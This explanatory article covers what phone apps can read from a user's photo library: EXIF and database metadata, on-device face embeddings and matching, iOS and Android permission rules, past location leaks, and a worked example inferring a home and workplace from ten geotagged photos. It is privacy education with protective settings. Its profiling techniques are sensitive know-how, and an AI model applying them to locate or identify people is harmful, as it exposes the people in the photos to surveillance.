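# What phone apps can learn from your photos: metadata and on-device face recognition

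## What photo access, photo metadata and face recognition are

Photo access is the permission that lets a phone app read pictures in the user's photo library. Full access covers every picture in the library and any added later. An app with full access can read each photo's metadata, which includes the time, the camera details and often the place, within the limits that iOS and Android put on location. It can also run face recognition on the phone without uploading anything. Grouping the faces by person is much easier than naming the people, because the names have to come from somewhere other than the faces. These are things an app can do, and finding out whether a given app does them takes different evidence.

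### The record behind one photo

Suppose someone takes a picture beside the Dom Tower in Utrecht on a May afternoon in 2026. The camera writes the image and, into the same file, a block of labelled fields in a standard format, EXIF (exchangeable image file format). The phone then adds an entry for the picture to its own photo database, which holds further facts, some of them about what the user did with the picture afterwards. Photo metadata means both together. For an iPhone, the (invented) record might look like this:

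| Field | Value | Where an app finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 52.0907 N, 5.1214 E | File and database |
| Time taken | 16 May 2026, 14:32:08 | File and database |
| Speed of the phone | 0.4 km/h | File |
| Camera model | iPhone 15 Pro | File |
| Software version | 26.4 | File |
| Lens | back triple camera, 6.765 mm, f/1.78 | File |
| Added to library | 16 May 2026, 14:32 | Database |
| Favourite | yes | Database |
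| Hidden by the user | no | Database |
| Caption | "Lena's birthday" | Database |

Android Developers' *ExifInterface*, Google's reference for the code library Android apps use to read EXIF, defines the speed field as the speed of the GPS receiver and the software field as the name and version of the camera's software or firmware. On an iPhone, the software field holds the iOS version at the time of the shot. The reference also lists many fields that are not in the record above, including the direction in which the camera pointed, the positioning error in metres, the distance to the subject, the serial number of the camera body, the name of the camera's owner and a free-form field in which manufacturers can record anything. No camera fills in all of these, and many photos have no coordinates, for instance because the user has refused the camera app access to location.

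*Exchangeable image file format for digital still cameras* (2024) is the photo metadata standard that JEITA, a Japanese electronics industry association, publishes jointly with a camera makers' association. Part of its guidance for editing software covers metadata fields that may identify people or organisations or let someone infer sensitive facts about them.

An app can query the photo library's database without opening any picture. Apple's *PHAsset* documents the object that an iPhone app receives for each item in the library. The object holds the dates of creation, modification and addition to the library, the location, the favourite and hidden marks and a star rating. It contains only metadata, and the image may not be on the phone, since the library can keep originals in the cloud. An app can therefore read the dates and locations of ten thousand photos without loading any of them.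 In iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system, Apple added two text fields, which *PHAssetExtendedMetadata* (2026) lists as a caption and keywords. Unlike a timestamp, a caption can contain a person's name.

Android keeps a comparable index, the media store. The system scans the phone's storage and lists the images it finds, including screenshots. According to Android Developers' *Access media files from shared storage*, apps that follow Android's current storage rules need a further permission to see a photo's location.

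### From a face to a list of numbers

The record above doesn't identify the people in the picture unless the caption includes their names. Otherwise, an app has to analyze the pixels in a fixed sequence of steps to identify them.

Face recognition starts with detection, in which a small model scans the picture and returns a box around each face, usually with the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. This model doesn't identify the person, and it detects a passer-by as readily as the phone's owner. Alignment then uses those positions to rotate, scale and crop the picture so that the eyes and mouth are at roughly the same pixels every time. Without this step, part of the difference between two pictures would come from head tilt.

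A neural network turns the aligned crop into a face embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. The press often calls it a faceprint. *FaceLiVTv2* (Setyawan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent network of this type for phones. The network takes a face image of 112 by 112 pixels (37,632 colour values), shrinks it in stages to a grid of 4 by 4 cells, weighs the cells by how much each helps to tell people apart, and outputs 512 numbers. It expects faces that other software has already detected and aligned, so an app that ships only this model cannot recognise anyone in an ordinary snapshot.

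Embeddings of the same person are similar because of how the network was trained. Setyawan and colleagues trained it on about 17 million pictures of 360,232 people, using a rule that rewards small angles between embeddings of the same person and large angles between embeddings of different people. The network learns a way of measuring faces that also works on people who were not in the training pictures, so an app can tell the members of Lena's family apart even if none of them appear in a research dataset.

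Since training works on angles, the usual comparison does too. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means more alike. With three numbers instead of 512, the arithmetic fits on a napkin. Say the network returns these embeddings for three faces:

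- Lena at the beach: (2, 1, 2)
- Lena at her birthday: (2, 2, 1)
- Her uncle: (1, −2, 2)

Each list has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. For the two pictures of Lena, the top of the fraction is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. For Lena at the beach and her uncle, the top is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. For Lena at her birthday and her uncle, the top is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every number in a list would not change these results, because the similarity depends only on the lists' directions.

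The app treats two faces as the same person when their similarity score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. At 0.6, the two photos of Lena match and the uncle matches neither. At 0.4, the uncle wrongly matches the photo of Lena at the beach. The 0.6 threshold applies only to this example, because scores run higher or lower from one network to the next. Embeddings from different networks can't be compared, so matching a face against a stored collection requires computing all the embeddings with the same network.

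Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares a match. The true match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it declares a match. For example, if 1 of 10,000 pairs of pictures of different people and 950 of 1,000 pairs of the same person score above the threshold, the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the true match rate is 95%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a true match rate means little without the false match rate. Researchers normally fix the false match rate, often written FAR in papers, and report the true match rate at that setting. Setyawan and colleagues fix it at 1 in 10,000 on two of their benchmarks, where the largest version of their network reaches a true match rate of about 95 to 97%.

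### Same person, same group, or a name

The word "recognition" covers three tasks, and a family album shows how far apart they are.

Face verification means deciding whether two faces belong to the same person, for example whether the girl in a beach photo is also the girl in a photo with a cake. The software compares the two faces once and applies a single threshold to the result. Unlocking a phone by face is also verification, since the phone compares the user's face with the owner's stored face.

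Clustering sorts the faces in an album into unnamed groups, one per person, such as "group 1, 640 pictures; group 2, 410 pictures; group 3, 95 pictures". It needs only the album itself. The software also needs a rule for conflicts, because two faces that both match a third may not match each other. At a threshold of 0.4, which is too low, the beach picture of Lena matches both her birthday picture and her uncle, but the birthday picture and the uncle score 0. A program that joins any two faces that match would put all three in one group. A program that compares each new face with the group's average would first combine the two Lenas into (2, 1.5, 1.5), then score the uncle against that at 0.23 and leave him out. Design choices like this affect how accurate the groups are, independently of the quality of the network.

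Identification puts a name to a face, and it needs a reference set, the stored faces of known people. The album doesn't include one, but an app might build a small one from names the user types in, pictures in the address book or the profile photo on the user's account. A company could also hold a large one on its servers. Without a reference set, an app can group photos of the same person but can't name that person, however good its network is.

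This is the main reason grouping faces is easier than naming them, but once the software has grouped the faces, a single label is enough to name a whole group. If the user tags one picture of the grandmother, the app has her name for the other 94. The captions that iOS 27 exposes could serve as a weaker hint of the same kind. If most pictures with "Lena" in the caption contain a face from group 1, a program can make a fair guess that group 1 is Lena.

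Wrong matches also become more common as the reference set grows, because the false match rate applies to each comparison. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, searching for one face among 20 relatives produces a wrong match about once in 500 searches, while searching among a million strangers produces about 100 wrong matches per search. A system for naming strangers therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one for sorting a family album, and it will miss more true matches.

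### Reading, computing and sending

An app can do three different things with photos, which public arguments about photo privacy tend to confuse. It can read a picture or its metadata, which moves the data from the system's library into the app. It can analyze that data on the phone, for example by detecting faces or computing embeddings. And it can send something to a server. An app can do each of these without doing the next. For example, a photo editor has to read a picture to show it, but doesn't have to analyze it or send anything to a server.

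An app can send information from a photo without sending the photo itself. At the usual four bytes per number, an embedding of 512 numbers is 2,048 bytes, about a thousandth the size of an ordinary phone photo. An app could run face recognition entirely on the phone and upload only the embeddings, and its developer could still truthfully say that the user's photos never leave the device. The statement would also be true if the app uploaded a list of the photos' coordinates and dates. "On-device" describes only where the computing happens, so an app may still send the results elsewhere.

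Platform documentation, such as the Apple and Google pages above, describes the most an app can read with a given permission. The permissions an app declares show which of this data that app could read. Neither shows that the app has read anything. To find that out, someone has to run the app and log its requests to the photo library.

*LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (Nguyen, Carminati and Ferrari, 2025) describes two basic methods for finding out what an app computes. Static analysis examines an app's code and the system functions it calls without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the app and watches what it does, which takes far more time, and a deceptive app can sometimes fool it. Static analysis can find a face recognition model in the app's files, together with the code that loads it. This is good evidence that the app can recognize faces but weaker evidence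 that it does, since apps contain plenty of code that never runs. The paper makes the same point about code that strips sensitive data from a picture before sharing, whose presence does not guarantee that the app runs it. Only observing the running app can confirm that it uses the code.

Sending leaves the clearest trace, because the data has to cross the network. Researchers put a proxy, a relay that they control, between the phone and the internet, decrypt the traffic and look for the fields they care about. In their MetaLeak project, Nguyen and colleagues first used static analysis to narrow 43,718 Android apps to the 26,230 that requested both storage and internet access. They then picked 5,000 popular ones and had testers share a picture from each on a virtual phone while a proxy recorded the outgoing traffic. Testing took three minutes per app on average, or about 250 hours in all.

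A test like this can prove that an app sent a photo's coordinates, but it is much worse at proving that an app never does, since a three-minute test of one function doesn't cover what happens overnight or after the next update. It also cannot detect face recognition that stays on the phone, which produces no traffic. A search for pictures and GPS fields could even miss an uploaded embedding, because it looks like any other block of numbers.

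Outside testing cannot show what happens to the data once it reaches a server. Outsiders rely mostly on the company's own statements and the files of regulators and courts to learn whether the company matched the faces against a reference set or kept the coordinates for years.

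## What iOS and Android allow an app to read

iOS and Android both give apps two ways to read the photos on a phone. An app can request permission to access all or part of the photo library, or it can open the system photo picker, which needs no permission and shares only the pictures the user selects. The two systems handle location data stored in photos differently, and Android's rules on it changed as recently as August 2026.

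### iPhone: one permission for the picture and its metadata

Apple's developer reference *PHAccessLevel* lists two levels of photo library access that an app can request: add-only, which lets it save pictures to the library but not read it, and read-write. An app that makes collages and saves them needs only add-only access. In 2020, Apple engineers told developers that a large share of apps only need to save images, while browsing, editing, camera and backup apps need full access.

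Before iOS 14, the permission to read the photo library was all or nothing. iOS 14 added limited access, which lets the user pick the photos an app may see, as MacRumors explained in *iOS 14 Privacy* (2020). The user can choose it for any app that requests the library, even if the developer has not prepared for it. The app then works with the chosen photos as if they were the whole library. Apple's documentation for the library interface includes a function that opens a system screen where the user can change the selection. According to Expo, a toolkit for building iPhone and Android apps from one codebase, iOS also shows an alert about the limited selection unless the developer turns it off.

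In the iPhone's settings, the user can set each app's photo access to None, Add Photos Only, Limited Access or Full Access. The iPhone also periodically reminds the user which apps have full access, according to MacRumors.

None of these levels treats location separately. According to Apple's *Photos & Privacy*, photo access on an iPhone extends to metadata such as location and depth. With full access, an app can therefore get every picture's coordinates, capture time and favourite mark from the photo database. Felix Krause, an iOS developer, used this permission to demonstrate the risk in 2017. Limited access reduces the number of photos an app can read, but not the metadata it gets for each one. Someone who selects twelve holiday photos for a printing app also gives it the place and time of each.

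The iPhone's system photo picker, also new in iOS 14, runs outside the app, so the app can't see the photos the user scrolls past. The files it returns normally contain their EXIF fields, including any location coordinates. Since iOS 17 (2023), the user can leave out the location through the picker's Options menu.

Apple's Photos app analyzes the library on the phone and sorts the faces into an album called People & Pets. Other apps don't receive the result, because the fields Apple documents for a photo don't include a person or face group. The caption and keyword fields Apple added in iOS 27 hold only text. To identify which pictures show the same person, an app has to run its own face recognition.

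### Android: a location permission without its own prompt

On Android 13 (2022) and later, an app requests the READ_MEDIA_IMAGES permission to read pictures made by other apps. On older versions, it requests the broader READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE. A camera app on Android 10 or later needs neither permission to read the photos it took, because Android treats those files as the app's own.

Through Android 9 (2018), an app with the storage permission could read photos' coordinates as well as the pictures themselves, and it could get the coordinates in bulk. CommonsWare's *EXIF Metadata Redaction*, a chapter of a programming book, describes how the media store used to read each picture's EXIF block and save the latitude and longitude as columns in its index. Android 10 (2019) stopped filling those columns. It also removes the coordinates when an app opens a photo through the media store. To get the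 original file with its coordinates, an app must hold a separate permission, ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION, and call the function setRequireOriginal for each picture.

This is slower than the iPhone's method because the app has to open every file, but the delay is too short to protect anyone. If each file takes 5 milliseconds, a library of 10,000 photos takes 50 seconds.

A separate permission helps users only if they can decide whether to grant it. Apps must request ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION while they run, which should give users that choice. But Ente, which makes a photo backup app, complained in *Capturing photo locations on Android 10+* (2022) that users can't see this permission and that Android grants it without asking them. In May 2022, Ente shipped an update that lacked the permission, and for eight days its app backed up photos without their locations. Android raised no error and returned a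 latitude and longitude of zero, a point in the Atlantic off West Africa.

Android's source code supports the complaint. In a change titled *Split access-media-storage from read-external-storage*, the Android Open Source Project added the location permission to its list of storage permissions. It also attached the location permission automatically to apps that target versions before Android 10 and request storage access. The grouping matters because users see the same message whichever permission in a group an app requests, as Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* Google's current guidance on Android Developers also recommends requesting the photo and location permissions in a single operation, so that users don't face several dialogs. A user who taps "allow" on a dialog about photos and videos should therefore assume that the app can also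 read the photos' locations, provided its developer declared the location permission.

Not every developer requests ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION. In Expo, the setting that requests it is off by default, so an app gets photos without coordinates unless its developer turns the setting on.

On Android 10 and later, an app needs a separate permission to read a photo's location. Nguyen and colleagues' statement that Android has no permission protecting EXIF metadata, so that storage access is enough to read it, is therefore out of date for location on those versions. It still holds for phones with Android 9 or older, and for EXIF fields such as capture time and camera model, which any app with access to the picture can read.

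Android's location permission for photos does not cover videos. According to Android Developers, an app that can already read a video file can get its location through a different function, which requires no additional permission. If the same person filmed the Dom Tower for ten seconds after taking the photo, an app with access to both files but without ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION would get the coordinates from the video but not from the photo.

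### Selected photos and Google Play's policy

Android 14 (2023) introduced its own form of limited access, called Selected Photos Access. To keep older apps working, Google added a compatibility mode, which the Android Developers Blog (2023) described before the release. In this mode, Android reports to the app that the user has granted full permission, but the app can see only the chosen pictures. A comment in the copy of Android's source code that the e Foundation hosts for its own variant of the system calls this a "false grant state". The state lasts until the app goes into the background, after which Android eventually withdraws access and the app has to ask again.

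An app updated for the new rules can manage the selection itself and let the user add photos later. Limited access probably doesn't hide the coordinates of the chosen photos, since Google's guidance puts the permissions for selected photos and location in the same request.

When a phone moves from Android 13 to Android 14, an app that had full access to photos keeps it automatically. The user has to go to the settings to switch the app to the new limited access.

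Google has also used its app store to reduce the number of apps that can request the whole photo library. In October 2023 it announced a policy, which a developer quoted on the Google Issue Tracker, its public bug tracker. From mid-2024, apps that use photos once or rarely were to switch to a system picker and drop the READ_MEDIA_IMAGES permission. Google's examples were uploading a profile picture, a playlist image or a photo of a cheque for a bank. From early 2025, only apps with a core need for broad access could keep the permission. The news site Android Authority reported that developers could apply for more time until 22 January 2025, and that Google said it would enforce the policy on everyone after that date. In April 2025 the Android Developers Blog (2025) described the restriction as in force, with photo managers and galleries as the typical exceptions.

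Many apps other than galleries may also apply for an exception, including social and communication apps, photo editors, platforms for user-made content, image search and QR code scanners, if the developer can show a need for broad access. Social and messaging apps are the most likely to have the user's name and contacts, so the policy gives the least protection against the apps that could learn the most from a face. The policy applies only to apps distributed through Google Play, and it restricts which apps may request access to the photo library but not what an approved app computes from the photos.

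Google has since added a further incentive to use the Android picker. Android Developers' *AEP guideline* requires apps in a Google Play programme to offer the picker in the main place where users select photos. Managing limited access well doesn't satisfy this requirement. Google exempts apps that process photos in bulk as part of their core purpose, apps that use only pictures in their own private storage, and apps with an equivalent picker.

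### The Android picker and the missing coordinates

Google introduced the photo picker it wants developers to use with Android 13 in 2022, and later made it available on many older phones. According to Android Developers' *Photo picker*, an app gets only the items the user selects and loses access to them when the phone restarts or the app stops, unless it requests longer access for work such as a large upload.

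From the start, the picker also removed the location. An app needs no permission to open the picker, so without the removal any app could have collected coordinates from people who thought they were sharing only an image. The picker left capture times in place. The forum post *Location coordinates (from phone) not loading since last update* describes a problem uploading pictures from an Android phone to iNaturalist, a site where people log sightings of plants and animals. The coordinates were missing, but the date and time loaded normally.

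For an app like iNaturalist, a photo of a beetle is nearly useless without its location. Developers from iNaturalist and ODK Collect, a tool for collecting data in the field, were among those who discussed the problem on the Google Issue Tracker. One commenter listed mushroom pickers, people who put holiday photos on a map, and many professional users as people affected. The same commenter made the developers' strongest argument, that Android already had a permission for the location in photos, so it was contradictory to block the location even when the user had granted that permission. Others argued that users should decide, and several asked for a switch in the picker.

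Google Play's photo policy intensified the dispute. One developer had switched to the picker, found that the coordinates were missing, and gone back to the old method, which needed the READ_MEDIA_IMAGES permission. The policy was about to take that permission away from apps that weren't galleries. In autumn 2024, a participant in the thread drafted a complaint about anti-competitive behaviour, based partly on Google having its own photo products, and asked others to send it to the European Commission on 8 November.

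Meanwhile, developers found ways around the picker. In the thread *Android app not reading picture location data*, iNaturalist advised users to open the picker's three-dot menu and choose "Browse", which opens Android's general file browser. Pictures selected there kept their coordinates. Developers on Google's tracker reported the same, and so did CommonsWare for files that an app opens through that browser on Android 10. Apps didn't need the ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission to read these coordinates, so for several years, whether an app could see a picture's location depended on which of two similar-looking screens the user chose it from.

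Accounts of Google's position differ. iNaturalist wrote that Google had refused to include GPS data in the picker. According to Android Authority's *Google is working to add more granular privacy controls* (2026), Google had said in 2022 that it would consider the idea as a feature request. The June 2026 article also reported text for a new dialog in the picker's code, and on 21 August Google confirmed the change. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026) describes how it works:

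- When an app requests location, the picker shows the question "Include location info?"
- If the user chooses "Don't include", the picker removes the coordinates as before. If the user chooses "Include location", the metadata stays as it was.
- Android remembers the answer for that app and doesn't ask again.
- A button in the bottom right corner of the picker lets the user change the answer at any time.

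The feature arrived with Android's August 2026 system update. Google's photo editor Snapseed was using it by the end of that month, and was the first app to do so, according to Android Authority's *This fan-favorite image editor is the first app* (2026).

By default, Android's photo picker gives apps pictures without coordinates, and an app has to request the location. Android Developers' *EmbeddedPhotoPickerFeatureInfo*, the reference for a version of the picker that sits inside an app's own screen, includes a setting for requesting location metadata for the selected items. Because of this default, Android's picker protects people who never think about metadata, while the iPhone's does not. However, the picker remembers the user's choice, so someone who includes the location for one landscape photo will also send it with next month's picture of their living room, unless they notice the small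 button in the corner.

On Android, then, the route by which an app gets the Utrecht photo decides whether it also learns the place:

| How the app gets the file | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Media store, with READ_MEDIA_IMAGES only | Removed |
| Media store, with ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION as well | Included |
| Photo picker, app doesn't request location | Removed |
| Photo picker, user chooses "Include location" | Included |
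| General file browser | Included, by developers' reports up to 2024 |
| A video from the same spot, with permission to read videos | Included |

### No permission covers the analysis

These rules control access to files and fields, but neither system has a permission for what an app computes from a picture. The list of permission groups on Android Developers includes one for reading image and video files from shared storage and none for analysing them. An app can therefore group the faces in a user's photos without showing any prompt beyond the one for the photos. The Face ID prompt on an iPhone is for unlocking an app with the phone's face sensor, and the app learns only whether the unlocking worked.

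When a user selects a profile picture through the picker, the app also receives all its pixels and can run a face model on it without asking. The picker and limited access protect the people in the other photos by keeping those photos from the app.

iOS and Android limit when and how long an app can work in the background. iOS gives an app about 30 seconds at a time for a routine refresh. For heavier processing it can grant several minutes, usually while the phone is idle, and it ends the job when the owner starts using the phone again. iOS 26 (2025) added longer jobs that the user has to start and that show their progress on the screen. Android normally stops a background job after 10 minutes. Longer jobs require a visible notification, and since Android 15 (2024) the type of job meant for processing media can run for at most six hours a day.

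These limits slow a scan but don't prevent it. An app can process a few hundred photos, save its place and continue at the next opportunity, or work while the user has it open. Full access helps because, unlike the temporary grant in Android's compatibility mode, it doesn't lapse when the app goes into the background. Any app can copy a picture into its own storage while it has access. Revoking the permission later stops the app from reading more photos, but it doesn't delete those copies or anything the app has computed from them.

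### How people understand the prompts

Permission prompts leave the decision to the user, so their usefulness depends largely on whether users understand them. Shen and colleagues collected the permission settings of 4,636 Android users, interviewed 20 people and ran two surveys, of 359 and 1,200 people. In one survey, they showed respondents real permission dialogs and asked them to tick everything the app could do if they agreed. Only 6.1% correctly identified what the permissions allowed.

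People understood the iPhone's photo prompt much better than average. According to the supplement to *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, 66 of 70 iPhone users knew that it let an app read all the photos on the device. Only about half of the 66 people who saw Android's storage prompt of the time realised that it let an app read other apps' photos as well as its own.

Four of those 66 Android users ticked "read your location", which the researchers counted as a mistake, presumably because they meant the phone's current position. But on the Android versions of that period, the storage permission did let an app read the coordinates in every photo, which could reveal where the user had been. The iPhone question didn't offer location as an answer, so the survey didn't measure how many people know that access to photos can reveal this.

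People also confuse access to the camera with access to the photo library. In the same survey, 41% of Android users and 33% of iPhone users thought the camera permission let an app read existing pictures and videos. Paneva, Winterhalter and colleagues (2025), in *User Understanding of Privacy Permissions in Mobile Augmented Reality*, found the same confusion years later when they asked 120 people from many countries about apps that overlay graphics on the camera image. Five of the 23 such apps they examined requested access to the gallery. Someone who believes the camera permission already lets an app read the gallery may see little reason to refuse the gallery prompt.

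Most people leave a permission in place after granting it. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) surveyed 309 smartphone users in the UK. Although 62.8% considered the photo permission highly sensitive, 57.9% had never removed any permission from any app. Some saw no need, and 8% didn't know how. Since Android also preserves full access through system upgrades, this suggests that many apps still have broad access granted before the narrower option existed. The survey figures are self-reported, and people may act differently when a real app interrupts them.

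Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 19 developers, and many of those who worked on iPhone apps were unsure whether the permissions for reading and adding photos opened the whole library or only particular pictures. Some developers who were uncertain about the scope of similar permissions requested all of them to keep the app from crashing. One requested access to the photo gallery instead of the camera because users seemed more willing to grant it. An app may therefore request the whole library because its developer was careless, rather than because the developer plans to use the data, and it's impossible to tell which from the permission alone.

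### Settings that reduce the risk

Users can limit what apps learn from their photos when they take a photo, when they give an app access and when they share a copy. Apple's *Camera and ARKit & Privacy* directs iPhone users to Settings > Privacy & Security > Location Services > Camera to keep coordinates out of new photos. If a photo already contains a location, the Options menu on the iPhone's sharing screen can leave it out of the copy. Turning off the camera's location makes the phone's map of photos less useful, and giving an app access to only some photos is awkward for a backup app, which needs them all.

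The settings differ in which risks they reduce. Those that change only metadata do nothing about faces.

| Setting | Past locations | Capture times | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera location off | Protects new photos; older ones keep their coordinates | No protection | No protection |
| System photo picker | Exposes chosen photos only. Android removes coordinates unless the user includes them; iPhone includes them unless the user removes them | Exposes chosen photos only | Exposes chosen photos only |
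| Limited access | Exposes chosen photos only, usually with their coordinates | Exposes chosen photos only | Exposes chosen photos only |
| Permission revoked | Stops further reading; the app may keep what it has copied | Same | Same, including any embeddings it has stored |
| Metadata stripped before sharing | Removes coordinates from the shared copy; the original keeps them | Removes times only if the tool clears every field; the iPhone's location switch doesn't | No protection |

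## What photo metadata reveals about a person

### DetectLocations

Felix Krause's 2017 demonstration app for the iPhone, DetectLocations, asked for access to the photo library and then showed users a map of where they had taken pictures, which it could do without looking at what the pictures showed. On the project page, *detect.location*, Krause writes that an app could read each picture's exact coordinates, its exact date and time, the speed at which the phone was moving, the camera model and other EXIF fields. He reports that reading this data from several years of photos took less than a second.

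The code was short. Ecosyste.ms' *detect.location*, a copy of the project's documentation, shows that the central part is a loop of a few lines that fetches every image in the library and reads its location, if it has one. Krause wrote the first version in under an hour and then spent a little longer on the display. Besides the map, the app drew the user's route from picture to picture and picked out the "fastest" photos. Apple approved it for the App Store on the first try.

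Krause also wrote that a developer could use this data to work out the user's workplace (wherever they are from 9 to 5), every camera they have owned and for how long, which college they attended, and whether they had recently moved from the suburbs to the city. With face recognition, according to Krause, a developer could also identify the user's friends and partner. Krause gave no figures for how often such guesses are correct.

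iOS 14 only partly fixed the issue, though the project page now opens with a note, dated 22 June 2020, that Apple fixed it in that release. In 2017 Krause had asked Apple for separate permissions for saving a picture, selecting a picture and reading the whole library. The request is posted as *Access to photo library exposes location data of complete library* (2017) on Open Radar, where developers share copies of their bug reports to Apple. iOS 14 added the missing middle option, limited access. With it, a loop like Krause's still runs but finds only the chosen pictures, and the app can't see the user's albums, as Apple's *Handle the Limited Photos Library in your app* (2020) explains.

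Krause also suggested an extra permission for metadata, which the iPhone still doesn't have. Apple's *location*, the current reference for the field that DetectLocations read, lists it as available since iOS 8 and mentions no restriction. An app with full access in 2026 therefore gets everything that DetectLocations had. According to Apple, full access also covers hidden photos, even if the hidden album is locked. The iPhone does warn that photos may contain data about location, depth and captions, in Apple's wording as quoted by 9to5Mac.

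### Location through the clipboard

An app could once get a photo's coordinates without any permission, as Mysk's *Precise Location Information Leaking Through System Pasteboard* (2020) demonstrated on iOS 13.3. The user had to let the Camera app use their location, take a photo with it and then copy that photo, for example to paste it into a message. The copy on the clipboard kept its EXIF fields, and any app the user opened next could read them.

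Mysk built a sample app, KlipboardSpy, that checked the clipboard whenever the app came to the foreground and saved the metadata of any photo with coordinates. The app also had a widget that read the clipboard each time the user swiped to the screen showing the widget. On an iPad, users could keep that screen permanently visible.

A copied photo might have come from someone else, so KlipboardSpy compared the camera model and iOS version in the photo's metadata with those of the phone it was running on. If both matched, the coordinates probably showed where the phone's owner had been, and the capture time showed when. The version check fails for photos taken before the owner's last iOS update.

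Mysk sent the article and code to Apple on 2 January 2020, and Apple replied that it saw no problem, but changed its position within months. Since iOS 14, according to Apple, iOS has notified users when an app reads clipboard content from another app, unless the user asked to paste. In iOS 16 (2022) the notice became a request for approval, as described in Apple's *UIPasteControl*. iOS 16.1 added a per-app setting with the options Ask, Deny and Allow, according to MacRumors' *iOS 16.1 Introduces New Copy-and-Paste Permission Settings on Per-App Basis* (2022).

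These changes control when an app may read the clipboard but don't alter the photo, so a picture the user pastes on purpose presumably still includes its coordinates. Mysk suspected that popular apps might already have collected locations this way, but gave no example.

### Home, work and travel from ten photos

Getting from coordinates to a person's home takes only a little more arithmetic. Suppose the owner of the phone from the Utrecht example took these ten photos in May 2026 (all invented, with photo 6 being the one at the Dom Tower):

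| Photo | Date and time | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wed 6 May, 22:41 | 52.1046 | 5.0981 |
| 2 | Thu 7 May, 11:20 | 52.0853 | 5.1702 |
| 3 | Sat 9 May, 23:15 | 52.1048 | 5.0984 |
| 4 | Tue 12 May, 15:47 | 52.0851 | 5.1706 |
| 5 | Wed 13 May, 07:05 | 52.1045 | 5.0979 |
| 6 | Sat 16 May, 14:32 | 52.0907 | 5.1214 |
| 7 | Sat 16 May, 21:58 | 52.1047 | 5.0980 |
| 8 | Wed 20 May, 10:09 | 52.0854 | 5.1699 |
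| 9 | Sat 23 May, 09:30 | 52.0894 | 5.1101 |
| 10 | Sat 23 May, 10:00 | 52.3791 | 4.9003 |

The app first needs distances. Over a few dozen kilometres the earth is flat enough for Pythagoras. A degree of latitude is about 111.2 km everywhere, while a degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude and is about 68.3 km around Utrecht:

$$d \approx 111.2\ \text{km}\times\sqrt{(\Delta\text{lat})^2+(\cos(\text{lat})\cdot\Delta\text{lon})^2}$$

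Photos 1 and 3 differ by 0.0002 degrees of latitude (22 m) and 0.0003 degrees of longitude (20 m), so they are about 30 m apart. If the app groups photos within 150 m of each other, it gets two groups. Photos 1, 3, 5 and 7 are all within 50 m of each other, and photos 2, 4 and 8 are all within 60 m. The other three photos don't belong to either group.

The owner took the first group of photos late in the evening or at seven in the morning, on four different dates, which suggests a home. The owner took the second group 5.4 km away, always on weekdays between ten and four, which suggests a workplace. An online map service can turn both locations into street addresses.

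Photos 9 and 10 were taken half an hour apart at places 35 km apart in a straight line, so their owner travelled at an average of at least 70 km/h, too fast for a bicycle. Both were taken at main railway stations, in Utrecht and Amsterdam, so the owner probably took a train.

Ten photos are too few to identify a home and workplace reliably. The three weekday pictures could come from a hospital where the owner visits a parent, and a night-shift worker's home and work labels would be the wrong way round. For someone who only takes pictures on holiday, the largest group might be a hotel. The grouping rule can also fail with too many photos. If the owner takes a picture every hundred metres on a walk from home, the rule puts the whole walk in the same group as the home.

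Pictures taken by other people also cause errors. If a friend sends a photo taken in Groningen at eleven at night and its metadata is intact, the app wrongly records that the phone's owner was there at that time. KlipboardSpy's comparison would catch many such pictures, but not those from a friend with the same phone model and iOS version. It would also exclude pictures the owner took with earlier phones, unless the app worked out which cameras the owner had used. Pictures saved from Facebook or Instagram cause less trouble because both services strip the metadata when they publish a photo, according to *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take* (Morris, Newman and colleagues, 2021).

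Many photos have no coordinates. *Characterizing International Travel Behavior from Geotagged Photos* found that only about 20% of 100 million Flickr photos from 2004 to 2014 had a location. Many cameras of that period had no GPS, so the share is probably much higher in a current phone library. An app can also estimate a missing location from photos taken shortly before or after. For example, a photo without coordinates from the same phone at 14:35 on 16 May must have been taken within a short walk of the Dom Tower.

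### Accuracy on real collections

The best measurements of how accurately photos reveal where people live come from Flickr. In *Towards Lifestyle Understanding*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2015) collected a year of public photos from each of 1,000 users in fourteen American urban areas, 423,047 geotagged photos in all. A program then guessed which 100-by-100-metre square contained each user's home. It chose the right square for 71% of users, placing its guess within 70.7 metres of the home. For 79%, the guess was within a kilometre.

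The program combined the timing of the photos with a neural network's estimate of whether each picture showed the inside of a home. Zheng and colleagues report a 16% gain over the simplest rule, which was to choose the square where the user took the most photos. That would mean the simple rule was right for about 60% of users.

The most useful timing clue was how a place's photos were spread over the year. More than half of the homes had photos from at least three months, while nearly 90% of other places had photos from only one. Nearly 20% of all home photos were taken in December, probably because of Christmas. The ten Utrecht photos cover less than three weeks, so an app could not use this clue on them, but it could on any library a few months old.

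To establish where people lived, Zheng and colleagues selected users who had posted geotagged photos with tags such as "home" or "kitchen" and checked those photos by hand. Every user in the study had therefore published at least one picture taken at home, which made their homes easier to locate than those of people who never do that. However, an app with full permission can access the entire library, and people probably take many more pictures at home than they publish.

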